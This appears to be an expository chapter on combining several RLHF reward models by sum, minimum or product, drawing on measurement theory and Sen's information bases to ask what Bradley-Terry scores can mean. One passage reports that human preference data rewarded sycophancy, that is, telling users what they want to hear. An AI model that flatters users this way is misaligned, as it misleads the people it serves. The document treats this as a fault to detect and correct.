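# Measurement and comparability assumptions behind summed, minimum and product rewards

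## When does a combined reward score mean anything?

A reward model is a trained function that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use these scores to shape its behavior. The language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as, using a term called the KL penalty. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

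Some developers use several reward models at once, for example one for helpfulness and another for avoiding harm. To combine the scores into one, they can add them, take the lowest or multiply them, and these formulas can favour different responses. Which formula makes sense depends on what the scores measure, and in particular on whether a point on one reward model can be compared with a point on another.

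### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are much better at recognising an acceptable response than at writing down what makes it acceptable. Reward models are therefore usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or another language model) sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

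To get from such choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, for the same prompt $x$, as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

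If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101, because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the difference. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "Only differences in scores matter".

Training then adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the training algorithm tries to reduce this loss:

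$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair in which the chosen response already leads by two points contributes a loss of about 0.13. If the chosen response trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the algorithm pushes the two scores towards the right order. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. No term in the loss refers to any other reward model, or to an outside standard of what a score of 5 should mean. (Exactly what comparisons can and cannot pin down is a question of its own.)

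### Why train one reward model per principle?

A single reward model must combine every consideration into one number. An annotator may have preferred a response for its accuracy, its tone or its caution, and the label does not record which. The problem gets worse when annotators disagree about values. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting one reward model to their pooled labels sets the trade-offs among those values but obscures how the conflict was resolved.

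The alternative is to split the judgement into principles, each a moral or behavioural standard that one reward model learns to score. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for a dozen principles, among them factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each principle, the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the better of two responses on that principle alone. This approach helps because a narrow question is easier to judge and to learn than "which response is better?". It also lets a developer see how a response scored on each principle and change the balance between principles without retraining the reward models.

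Sycophancy is an example of the last point. When Williams fitted weights for the principles to a dataset of human preferences, only sycophancy got a negative weight, which indicated that people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. A developer with separate reward models can see that weight and set it to zero, whereas with a single reward model the tendency would have been hidden in the overall score. In a direct test, crowdworkers also preferred a Llama-2-7b model trained on the combined scores, by a large margin, to one trained on a single reward model.

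*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic has published for its model Claude into 329 separately scored criteria, and used 89 of them in its experiments. A language model assigns the scores directly, so they do not come from a Bradley-Terry fit. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with starting weights fitted to rankings that a language model made using the constitution as its guide. The weights determine how the reward trades one principle against another. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful.

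There is also a philosophical reason to use several reward functions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that they are easier to interpret in moral terms than a single one, because each can stand for a different moral reason or a different way an action can be good. This interpretation leaves open how the reasons combine.

### Adding, taking the lowest, multiplying

A formula that turns the scores of several reward models into one number or one ranking is an aggregation rule. Write $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the scores that $n$ reward models give to the same response. The three rules at issue are

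$$\text{sum: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad\quad \text{minimum: } \min_i\, r_i \qquad\quad \text{product: } \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Developers often use a weighted sum, picking a number $w_i$ for each principle and computing $\sum_i w_i r_i$. The plain sum is the case where every weight is 1. Adding is the most common choice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, say that existing approaches generally sum all the rewards, and Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for objectives that no single policy can maximise together.

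Under the minimum, a response's combined reward is its lowest score. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or well-being into one ranking, this rule is called maximin, the sum is called the utilitarian rule, and the product is called the Nash (or Bernoulli-Nash) rule. Williams takes the $n$-th root of the product, which does not change the ranking as long as all scores are positive.

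An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for avoiding harm, score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | First model | Second model | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | **7** | 1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | **3** | 9 |
| C | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | **10** |

A has the highest sum, B the highest minimum and C the highest product. A has a higher sum than B because it scores three points more on helpfulness and only two points less on avoiding harm. B has the highest minimum because neither of its scores falls below 3. C has a higher product than B because its helpfulness score is a third higher, while its score for avoiding harm is only a sixth lower.

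Critics of the sum tend to object to winners like A. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) says the key problem with adding raw rewards is that strong performance on one property can balance out poor performance on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes two responses with the same total, one acceptable on both counts and the other helpful but dangerously harmful. These are ethical objections to letting strengths make up for certain failures, but they assume that the scores can show where a failure begins. Someone who rejects A because its second score is "only 1" assumes that 1 is low in some sense beyond being smaller than 2.5 and 3.

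Williams tested seven formulas for combining rewards, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the product, and found differences in win rate that were indistinguishable from noise. That comparison used a small model, GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judgements on some of the principles were also fairly strongly correlated, and the choice of rule matters less when scores rise and fall together. Liang and colleagues trained two small models on science questions, measuring both correct answers and correct format, and found that the better rule depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got an overall score of 63.2 when trained on the sum and 54.3 when trained on the product. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B did better with the product, scoring 44.4 against 41.4 for the sum. The rule can therefore matter a good deal, but neither experiment gives a general reason to prefer one, and such a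 reason has to come at least in part from what the scores mean.

### What numbers can carry

Measurement theory starts from the observation that arithmetic on measurements does not always tell us something about the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30 degrees. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by which arithmetic operations are meaningful on them, and three of his types matter here.

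On an **ordinal scale**, only the order carries information. Race placings, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. Relabelling the places 1, 2, 3 as 1, 4, 9, or making any other change that keeps the order, would lose nothing. Questionnaires raise the same difficulty. If people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

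Celsius temperature is an **interval scale**. Its zero and the size of its degree are conventions, but comparisons between differences are meaningful. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 0 to 10, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The claim that 60 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 30 does not hold in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees. Multiplying all the numbers on an interval scale by a positive constant changes the unit, and adding a constant changes the offset, but neither loses any information.

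Mass is measured on a **ratio scale**. Zero kilograms means no mass, so only the unit is a convention, and a 4 kg bag is twice as heavy as a 2 kg bag whether we weigh them in kilograms or pounds. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant preserves these ratios, but adding a constant does not.

This gives a test for aggregation rules. If two sets of numbers carry the same information, the rule must rank the options the same way for both. A rule that fails depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write the numbers down. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states the formal version for people's well-being, which requires that the ranking stay the same under every change of scale that leaves the information intact. How many changes qualify depends on what information the numbers carry about how one person compares with another, and social choice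 theorists have worked through the main possibilities.

Temperatures show how the test works. A desert town is 30°C at noon and 5°C at midnight, while a coastal town is 15°C at both times. To decide which town is warmer overall, someone might add each town's two readings, take the lower one or multiply them. The table gives the results, with the higher result for each method in bold.

| How the readings are written | Sum (desert / coast) | Minimum (desert / coast) | Product (desert / coast) |
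|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Celsius | **35** / 30 | 5 / **15** | 150 / **225** |
| Both in Fahrenheit | **127** / 118 | 41 / **59** | **3,526** / 3,481 |
| Noon in Celsius, midnight in Fahrenheit | 71 / **74** | **30** / 15 | **1,230** / 885 |

Converting both thermometer readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which place ranks first by sum or by minimum, but it does change which ranks first by product. The coast ranked first by product in Celsius only because of where that scale puts zero.

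The last row is the troubling one for reward models. Each column is still a valid record of temperature on an interval scale, yet all three rules now give the opposite of their Celsius results. With real thermometers, we would avoid this mistake by converting the readings to a common scale first. But to do that we need to know how the two thermometers' scales relate, and that information is not in either column. Without it, we could not tell from any of the three results which town is warmer.

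The test only excludes rules that need information the numbers do not contain, so a rule can pass without being good. For example, ranking towns by noon temperature and ignoring the night gives the same answer in all three rows.

### The exchange rate nobody chose

Two separately trained reward models come with no way to convert one model's scores into the other's, but the scores can still be added. A developer who adds them sets how much avoidance of harm a point of helpfulness is worth, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

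Even hand-written rewards show the effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. In a plain sum, going from worst to best on correctness changes the total six times as much as doing so on format. That ratio may be sensible, but it follows from the ranges, and rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 for tidiness would change how much it counts relative to format.

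Explicit weights give a developer less control than they seem to, because a weight multiplies whatever unit the score already has. A weight of 2 on harm avoidance doubles an influence that may have been arbitrary to begin with. Liang and colleagues conclude that weights are an unreliable way to control trade-offs, because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration. Overlap between principles distorts the weights further, even after each reward has been normalised. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) shows that when rewards are correlated, a weighted sum counts their shared variation once for each reward. If a developer weights toxicity, harm and helpfulness equally, for example, whatever toxicity and harm have in common may receive closer to double weight.

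A careful developer could have noticed the factor of six in the tool-calling rewards by reading their ranges in the specification, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range.

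## Which kinds of information can scores carry?

To judge whether a rule uses more information than Bradley-Terry scores contain, we need a precise way to describe that information. Economists developed one for another purpose. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied how to combine several people's rankings of the same options into one ranking for society, and proved that no method satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking demands. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Amartya Sen with the now standard diagnosis that Arrow's methods used too little information. Rankings don't show how much better one option is for someone, or who is worse off than whom. In 1970 Sen therefore started from numbers instead, and asked separately which features of those numbers a method may use.

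### From people to reward models

Sen starts with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each person. Each entry gives the option's value for that person. A **social welfare functional** is a rule that turns every such table into a ranking of the options, with ties allowed. Because the rule covers every table, including those that never come up, we can check whether the ranking changes when we write the same facts in different numbers.

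To apply this to reward models, fix a prompt. The options are the possible responses, the people become reward models, and the entry $r_i(y)$ is the score that model $i$ gives to response $y$ (the prompt is the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out). Ranking responses by their total score is then a social welfare functional:

$$y \succsim z \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(z)$$

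Here $y \succsim z$ means $y$ ranks at least as high as $z$. Ranking by the lowest score is another such functional, and so is ranking by the product if we allow only tables whose scores are all positive.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that we can read Sen's functional as multi-objective decision theory, in which one observer weighs an option from several points of view. They use the term "evaluation functions" instead of "utilities" because the numbers could also record life expectancy or a person's opportunities. The definitions work the same way when each column holds the scores for a principle, but some of the ethical axioms don't carry over so easily. Economists usually require the ranking to stay the same when two people swap places, since nobody should count for more because of who they are, but there is no such reason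 to treat helpfulness and avoiding harm equally.

Some AI researchers already use this approach. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), a paper on agents with different reward functions, calls it "crucial" that the result stay the same when the offset and unit of the rewards change. It criticizes earlier proposals based on the product and the minimum for failing this requirement.

### Eight information bases

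An **information base** is the set of statements about scores that count as meaningful. Economists usually specify one by listing the changes of scale that leave all those statements true. The test from the temperature example, known as **invariance**, requires a rule to give the same ranking before and after any of these changes.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared six such bases, and Bossert and Weymark (2004), in *Utility in Social Choice*, survey the main ones that economists have studied since. Eight of them are useful for reward models. In the table, each $a$ can be any number, each $b$ any positive number, and each $\phi$ any transformation that keeps the order of the numbers. A subscript $i$ means that the choice can differ from one reward model to the next.

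| Allowed change to the scores $r_i$ | Statements that stay meaningful | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_i(r_i)$: separate increasing transformations | The order of responses on each model | Ordinal, non-comparable |
| $\phi(r_i)$: one common increasing transformation | The order of all scores, including scores on different models | Ordinal, fully comparable |
| $a_i + b_i r_i$: separate offsets and units | Ratios of differences within one model | Cardinal, non-comparable |
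| $a_i + b\,r_i$: separate offsets, common unit | Ratios between a difference on one model and a difference on another | Cardinal, unit-comparable |
| $a_i + r_i$: separate offsets only | The exact size of differences within each model | Translation scale |
| $a + b\,r_i$: common offset and unit | The order of all scores, and ratios of any differences | Cardinal, fully comparable |
| $b_i r_i$: separate units, fixed zero | Ratios of scores within one model | Ratio scale, non-comparable |
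| $b\,r_i$: common unit, fixed zero | Ratios of any two scores | Ratio scale, fully comparable |

The three invented responses from the earlier example show which claims each base supports. Response A scored 6 for helpfulness and 1 for avoiding harm, B scored 3 on both, and C scored 4 and 2.5.

If each model's scores can be given a different increasing transformation, we know that A beats B on helpfulness and that B beats A on avoiding harm, but we can't compare a score for helpfulness with a score for avoiding harm. If the transformation has to be the same for both models, we also know that A's score for avoiding harm is the lowest of all six.

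If the scores have separate offsets and units, we can say that moving from B to A raises helpfulness three times as much as moving from B to C, but we can't compare a gain in helpfulness with a loss in avoiding harm. With a common unit, we can also say that A's three-point lead over B on helpfulness is one and a half times as large as its two-point deficit on avoiding harm, even if the two models' offsets are unrelated. If only the offsets are arbitrary, we can add that the lead is exactly three points, which we might want to say if a point always stood for the same change in predicted choices. d'Aspremont and Gevers remark that it is natural to treat such a unit as comparable between columns.

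If the two models' scores share an offset and a unit, we can compare both levels and gains across the models. However, adding the same constant to all the scores leaves this information unchanged. Roberts points out that a society in abject poverty then looks the same as one with unlimited riches. For reward models, a prompt to which every available response is terrible can look the same as one to which every response is excellent.

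A fixed zero makes ratios of scores meaningful. Suppose that a score of zero from each model means the response has no merit on that model's principle. If each model has its own unit, we can say that response A is twice as helpful as response B when its helpfulness score is twice as high, but we can't say that a 6 for helpfulness is more than a 3 for avoiding harm. If the models also share a unit, we can say that it is twice as much.

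### Why more allowed changes mean less information

Each time we allow another change of scale, we must give up every statement that the change could make false. Roberts describes this as grouping all possible tables by the information they carry. The rule must give the same ranking for every table in a group. When we allow more changes, groups merge, and the ranking can no longer depend on the differences between them.

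In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers count the groups of score tables that each of the two ordinal bases distinguishes. With two reward models, three responses and no ties, a common ordinal scale gives 720 groups, because the six scores can stand in 6! = 720 orders. Two separate ordinal scales give 36, because each model can order the three responses in 3! = 6 ways. Each of these 36 groups therefore combines 20 of the 720. The survey compares separate ordinal scales to disconnected contour maps, where we can tell which of two points is higher only if they are on the same map.

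A developer who assumes a poor information base claims to know very little about how the scores relate. That assumption is cautious, but it leaves few rules to choose from, and most of those look bad. Claiming to know more allows a wider choice of rules, but the developer must defend the claim.

The sum, the minimum and the product all compare two responses using only the scores of those two. Blackorby and Bossert show that for rules of this kind, separate interval scales for each model are no more informative than separate ordinal scales. Suppose a model scores A at 6 and B at 3, and someone relabels these scores as 100 and 2, keeping their order. Multiplying both scores by 98/3 and subtracting 96 gives the same result, so the relabeling is equivalent to a change of unit and offset. This is true of any relabeling that keeps the order of two different scores, so a rule that ignores every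 change of unit and offset must ignore everything except the order. A difference between one model's scores is informative only when compared with another difference, which requires at least a third response.

A common offset is also useless on its own if it is arbitrary and the units are separate, as d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977. To see why, add 1 to both models' scores, double the second model's scores, subtract 1 from both, and halve the second model's scores. Each step is allowed because it either moves both offsets together or changes one model's unit. Together, the steps leave the first model's scores unchanged and raise the second model's by half a point. Since the rule's result must not change at any step, it must not change when the offsets move separately either. The table therefore has a row for separate units with a fixed zero but none for separate units with a common,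 arbitrary offset.

### Comparing levels without gains, and gains without levels

The bases don't form a single sequence in which each adds something to the one before. The most important break is between level comparability and unit comparability, because the minimum relies on comparisons of levels and the sum on comparisons of gains.

Suppose first that we can compare levels but not gains. We may then replace every score on both models with its natural logarithm, because this applies the same increasing transformation to all of them.

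| | A: helpfulness | A: avoiding harm | B: helpfulness | B: avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Logarithms of both models' scores | 1.79 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ten points added for avoiding harm | 6 | 11 | 3 | 13 |

Taking logarithms preserves the comparison of levels, so A's score for avoiding harm is still the lowest and its score for helpfulness is still the highest. It does not preserve the comparison of gains, because A's lead on helpfulness was larger than its deficit on avoiding harm (3 against 2) but is now smaller (0.69 against 1.10).

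The last line of the table shows the opposite case, in which the models share a unit but have separate offsets. A still leads by three points on helpfulness and trails by two on avoiding harm, but its lowest score is now 6, for helpfulness, while B's lowest is 3. The minimum reward therefore now ranks A above B instead of B above A.

Both situations can arise in practice. If annotators grade responses as poor, fair, good or excellent, and apply the same standards to every principle, they can say that a response does better on helpfulness, where it is "good", than on avoiding harm, where it is "fair". But as with the questionnaire answers from 1 to 7, the steps between grades may differ in size.

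Gains may be comparable even when levels are not. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) mentions experiments in which people match a pair of sounds with a pair of lights so that the difference in loudness seems as great as the difference in brightness. They never have to say whether a sound is louder than a light is bright. Strength of preference may work the same way. My preference for keeping my job over losing it can be stronger than your preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream, even if jobs and ice cream can't be placed on a common scale.

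Some of the more informative scales also can't be ranked by how much information they carry. If only the offsets are arbitrary, we can say that A leads B by exactly three points, but not that A scores twice as much. If zero is fixed and only the common unit is arbitrary, we can say that A scores twice as much as B, but the size of its lead in points depends on the unit chosen.

### A new label or a real change?

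Invariance excludes rules that many people would find attractive. Roberts gives an example with a common offset and a common unit, which is already a lot of information. If a rule ranks (10, 10) level with (8, 14), it must also rank (10, 10) level with (6, 18). This is because doubling every score and then subtracting 10 is an allowed change, which leaves (10, 10) as it is and turns (8, 14) into (6, 18).

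A developer who would give up two points of harm avoidance for four points of helpfulness must also be willing to give up four for eight, and eight for sixteen. The developer can't become more reluctant to make such trades as the harm grows.

Sen identified the source of the problem in 1977. If every number in the table doubles, the unit may have halved, or everyone may be twice as well off. The table looks the same in both cases, so the invariance requirement applies to both, even though only the first is just a change of unit.

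Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate this with an example about the well-being of two people, which works equally well for two reward models. Response $y$ scores (40, 70) and response $z$ scores (50, 50). A rule ranks the responses by their total scores if all four scores are at least 25, the minimum acceptable level, and by their lowest scores otherwise. It chooses $y$, with 110 points against 100. If both responses become half as good, they score (20, 35) and (25, 25). One of $y$'s scores is now below 25, so the rule chooses $z$.

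Finally, someone halves the unit, so the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Invariance requires the rule to keep choosing $z$, because only the unit has changed. But the table is identical to the first, for which the rule chose $y$. In Sen's framework a rule can't give two answers for one table, so this rule is excluded. Yet the rule is quite sensible, and many developers would like to add up a response's strengths only after it has met a minimum standard on every principle.

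Morreau and Weymark solve this by adding the scales to the framework. For them, a scale consists of the values a score can take and an interpretation that fixes what each value means. The rule takes both the scores and their scales as input, and invariance applies only when the two change together. In the example, halving the unit moves the acceptable level from 25 to 50, so the rule can treat $y$'s score of 40 as too low. The drawback is that invariance then excludes very little. On any one set of scales, we can choose whatever ranking satisfies our other principles, and invariance only determines how that ranking translates to other scales.

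### Rules that choose their own yardstick

Nebel goes further and removes the numbers. The value of a life for someone is not itself a number, just as a person's height is not, so Nebel defines rules directly on the values and the relations between them. Doubling every value then changes how well off everyone is instead of just relabelling the same values, so we need an argument to show that the ranking must stay the same.

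Nebel then constructs rules that use only the information in a given base but still violate the invariance condition that usually goes with it. One rule sets a special level for each person and ranks options by how many people they put above their levels. It requires no comparison between people, and within each person it uses only the order of the options. Nebel compares it to a collector who keeps only minerals above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale, which is ordinal and which the collector treats as only ordinal. For reward models, the rule would rank responses by how many principles they pass the threshold on.

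Another of these rules bears directly on the sum. For each person, pick one difference in value as a yardstick and measure all that person's gains and losses in multiples of it. Then add up these multiples:

$$y \succsim z \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i(y) - r_i(z)}{\kappa_i} \ge 0$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the yardstick for model $i$, for instance the difference between its scores for two particular responses. This gives a weighted sum even for scores that we cannot compare at all. A developer can therefore add scores without unit comparability by first choosing a yardstick for each model, provided that the choice of yardsticks is part of the rule.

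Nebel also observes that the list of allowed changes depends on what we let arithmetic stand for. We usually represent a gap in value by a difference between two numbers, but a ratio would serve just as well. This is easy to see in the Bradley-Terry model. If we write $s = e^r$ for the "strength" of a response, the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses is

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

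The strengths and the scores give the same predictions, but adding a constant to the scores multiplies the strengths by a constant. Ranking responses by the sum of their scores is therefore the same as ranking them by the product of their strengths. We can't say whether a developer is adding or multiplying until we know whether the reward models output scores or strengths.

### The network outputs particular numbers

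A developer might object that a trained reward model outputs particular numbers, and that adding them is a definite procedure. If the model gives response A a 1 for avoiding harm, the developer may see no reason to care about an imaginary copy that would have given it an 11. In Morreau and Weymark's terms, there is only one set of scales, so an invariance requirement has no other scales to apply to. d'Aspremont and Gevers also recognise this limiting case, in which every number counts exactly as written. They compare the observer to a consumer choosing between bundles of goods in exact quantities, but add that evaluations of people's lives are rarely so precise.

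A definite procedure can still be arbitrary. Nebel, who rejects invariance as a strict requirement, gives what he calls a "grotesque" example. We know only how each person ranks the options, so we choose some numbers that fit each ranking, add them up, and call the total the social value. Nebel argues that no morally significant relation could correspond to this total, just as nothing in physics corresponds to an object's mass in grams plus its height in inches. The sum of two raw reward scores is equally arbitrary if nothing connects their units.

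Something like the relabelled copy could also arise in practice. Bradley-Terry predictions don't depend on the offset, so two training runs can fit the annotators' choices equally well and still produce different offsets. If a new version of the harm-avoidance model scored every response to the prompt in our example ten points higher, taking the minimum would favour A instead of B, even though nobody had changed their mind about harm. How much offsets differ between real training runs is an empirical question.

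This also limits where Nebel's objection applies. The objection concerns real changes in well-being, and there may be facts about well-being that no evidence could reveal. If a reward score means nothing beyond the choices it predicts, a change that preserves all those predictions only relabels the scores. Morreau and Weymark agree with Sen that the ranking should stay the same in that case. The objection still applies when something outside the comparisons gives the score a meaning. For example, a developer may set a threshold at the score of a response that reviewers judged barely acceptable. If someone relabels the scores, the threshold changes with them and the rule gives the same answer. A threshold fixed at the number 25 would not change, so it would represent a different standard.

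Nebel considers an argument for invariance that rests on evidence. If we could never distinguish between two assignments of value, and the right ranking depended on which was correct, we could never know the right ranking. Nebel replies that it may be unknowable, which is a respectable position in ethics but gives a developer nothing to train on. More usefully, he also replies that we may be able to judge directly that one option is better overall, and infer the values from such judgements. Developers do something similar when they ask people which response is better overall and fit the weights of the principles to the answers.

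Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from unavailable information. Whether a gain in helpfulness is larger than a loss in avoiding harm may be meaningless, because no fact exists about it, or unavailable, because the developer hasn't collected any data on it. The information base is a permanent limit only in the first case. In the second, it describes the present data, and the developer can look for more.

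Even someone who rejects invariance as a principle can use it to find out what a result depends on. We change one model's offset or unit and see when the ranking reverses. The table shows this test for A and B, with only the scores for avoiding harm changed.

| Rule | Original winner | Multiplying the harm-avoidance scores reverses the result if | Adding to the harm-avoidance scores reverses the result if |
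|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | the factor is above 1.5 | never |
| Minimum | B | the factor is above 3 | the constant is above 2 |
| Product | B | never | the constant is above 1 |

A developer who chooses A because it has the higher sum needs a reason to think that a point for avoiding harm is worth less than one and a half points of helpfulness, but doesn't have to justify the offset. B's win under the product doesn't depend on the unit, but it would disappear if the zero for avoiding harm were just over one point lower. A developer who uses the minimum has to justify both the offset and the unit, although the result in this example tolerates larger errors in them.

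## What does a reward model trained on comparisons measure?

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. How much we can learn about levels and units from a fitted reward model therefore depends on what information those differences contain and what we believe about the annotators who made the comparisons.

### A separate zero for every prompt

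The constant that we can add to a reward model's scores without changing its predictions can differ from prompt to prompt, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt, and replace each score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so the predicted choices and the loss stay exactly as they were.

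Suppose a helpfulness model scores responses A, B and C from the earlier example at 6, 3 and 4, and two answers to a tax question at 5 and 2. A second model that lowers both tax scores by 100, to −95 and −98, and keeps the other scores the same fits the annotators' choices equally well. So the first model's scores don't show that A is more helpful than the better tax answer.

A trained network still sets some overall level for each prompt's scores. Similar prompts tend to get similar levels because the same parameters score every prompt, but no annotator judged whether those levels were right. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, notes that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare only poems with poems and code with code, the data don't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.

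Developers could connect the prompts by asking annotators to compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to avoid this. They also show that, under fairly general assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average, so annotators label them correctly more often. With enough of these comparisons, only one constant per reward model would remain undetermined. But annotators would have to make sense of the question, and there may be no stable answer to whether one response is better as a poem than another is as tax advice.

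For a developer with a single reward model, the constants that comparisons leave undetermined do no harm. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that two reward functions rank all language models the same way by average reward exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. Every language model has to answer every prompt, so each constant adds the same amount to every model's average. With two reward models, as we saw, the constants can change which response wins under the minimum rule. A developer could fix the constants by measuring scores relative to a reference response, if there is one whose level means the same on both principles.

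### The unit comes from the noise

Annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, and Bradley-Terry scores get their unit from this inconsistency. Sun and colleagues spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Each response has a true quality $u$, but an annotator perceives that quality with some error, and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution) of width $s$, then

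$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{s}\right).$$

The standard Bradley-Terry model has no width parameter $s$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general noise model by setting the width to one. This is only a convention, since doubling both the qualities and the width leaves every probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about weighted rewards. Multiplying the weights and the noise level by the same number gives identical choices, so the total weight has to be fixed, in this case at one, to distinguish the weights from the noise level.

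A fitted score is quality divided by noise. Suppose one response is two units better than another on both helpfulness and avoiding harm, but annotators' judgments of helpfulness are twice as noisy. Its lead will be two points on the harm model and one point on the helpfulness model.

Gaps of one, two and three points correspond to preference rates of about 73%, 88% and 95% only if the noise is logistic. Sun and colleagues also consider normally distributed noise, an older assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The table converts the same preference rates into gaps under each assumption, scaled so that 73% is always one point.

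| Share of annotators who prefer the first response | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 99.8% | 6 | 4.6 |

The gaps have the same order in both columns but different ratios. With logistic noise, one improvement that 99.8% of annotators recognise is worth more than five that 73% recognise, but with normal noise it is worth less.

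### Three readings of the same scores

Bradley-Terry scores belong to different information bases depending on how we interpret the noise, and there are three plausible interpretations. Under each, the allowed changes to the scores may also differ between prompts, at least in the offset.

| What we believe about the noise | Allowed change to the scores | Information base |
|---|---|---|
| It is logistic, and a point stands for the same amount of value on every principle | $a_i + r_i$ | Translation scale |
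| It is logistic, but its size differs between models or has nothing to do with importance | $a_i + b_i r_i$ | Cardinal, non-comparable |
| It is not logistic, or the labels show no noise | $\phi_i(r_i)$ | Ordinal, non-comparable |

In the earlier example, response A leads B by three points on helpfulness and trails by two on avoiding harm. If the scores came from Bradley-Terry models, about 95% of annotators would choose A as more helpful, and about 88% would choose B as less harmful. Summing the scores as if a noise unit were worth the same on both scales treats the 95% as a larger advantage than the 88%. A then has the higher sum because annotators agree slightly more about helpfulness than about harm.

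Someone who accepts the logistic model but doubts that agreement measures importance has to treat each reward's offset and unit as arbitrary. Blackorby and Bossert showed that a rule comparing two responses using only their own scores can then rely only on the order of the scores within each reward. In practice, the second reading is therefore almost as restrictive as the third.

The third reading applies when the noise model is wrong, which developers can test if they have repeated labels for the same pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. So if 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model requires that 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact scores exist only when these log-odds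 sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

Passing this test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. According to the same paper, a habit, such as always favouring concise answers or familiar formats, can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The fitted scores then include the habit, and can rank the worse response higher if the habit outweighs the difference in quality the annotator notices. Without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate what annotators value, what they attend to and what they choose by default.

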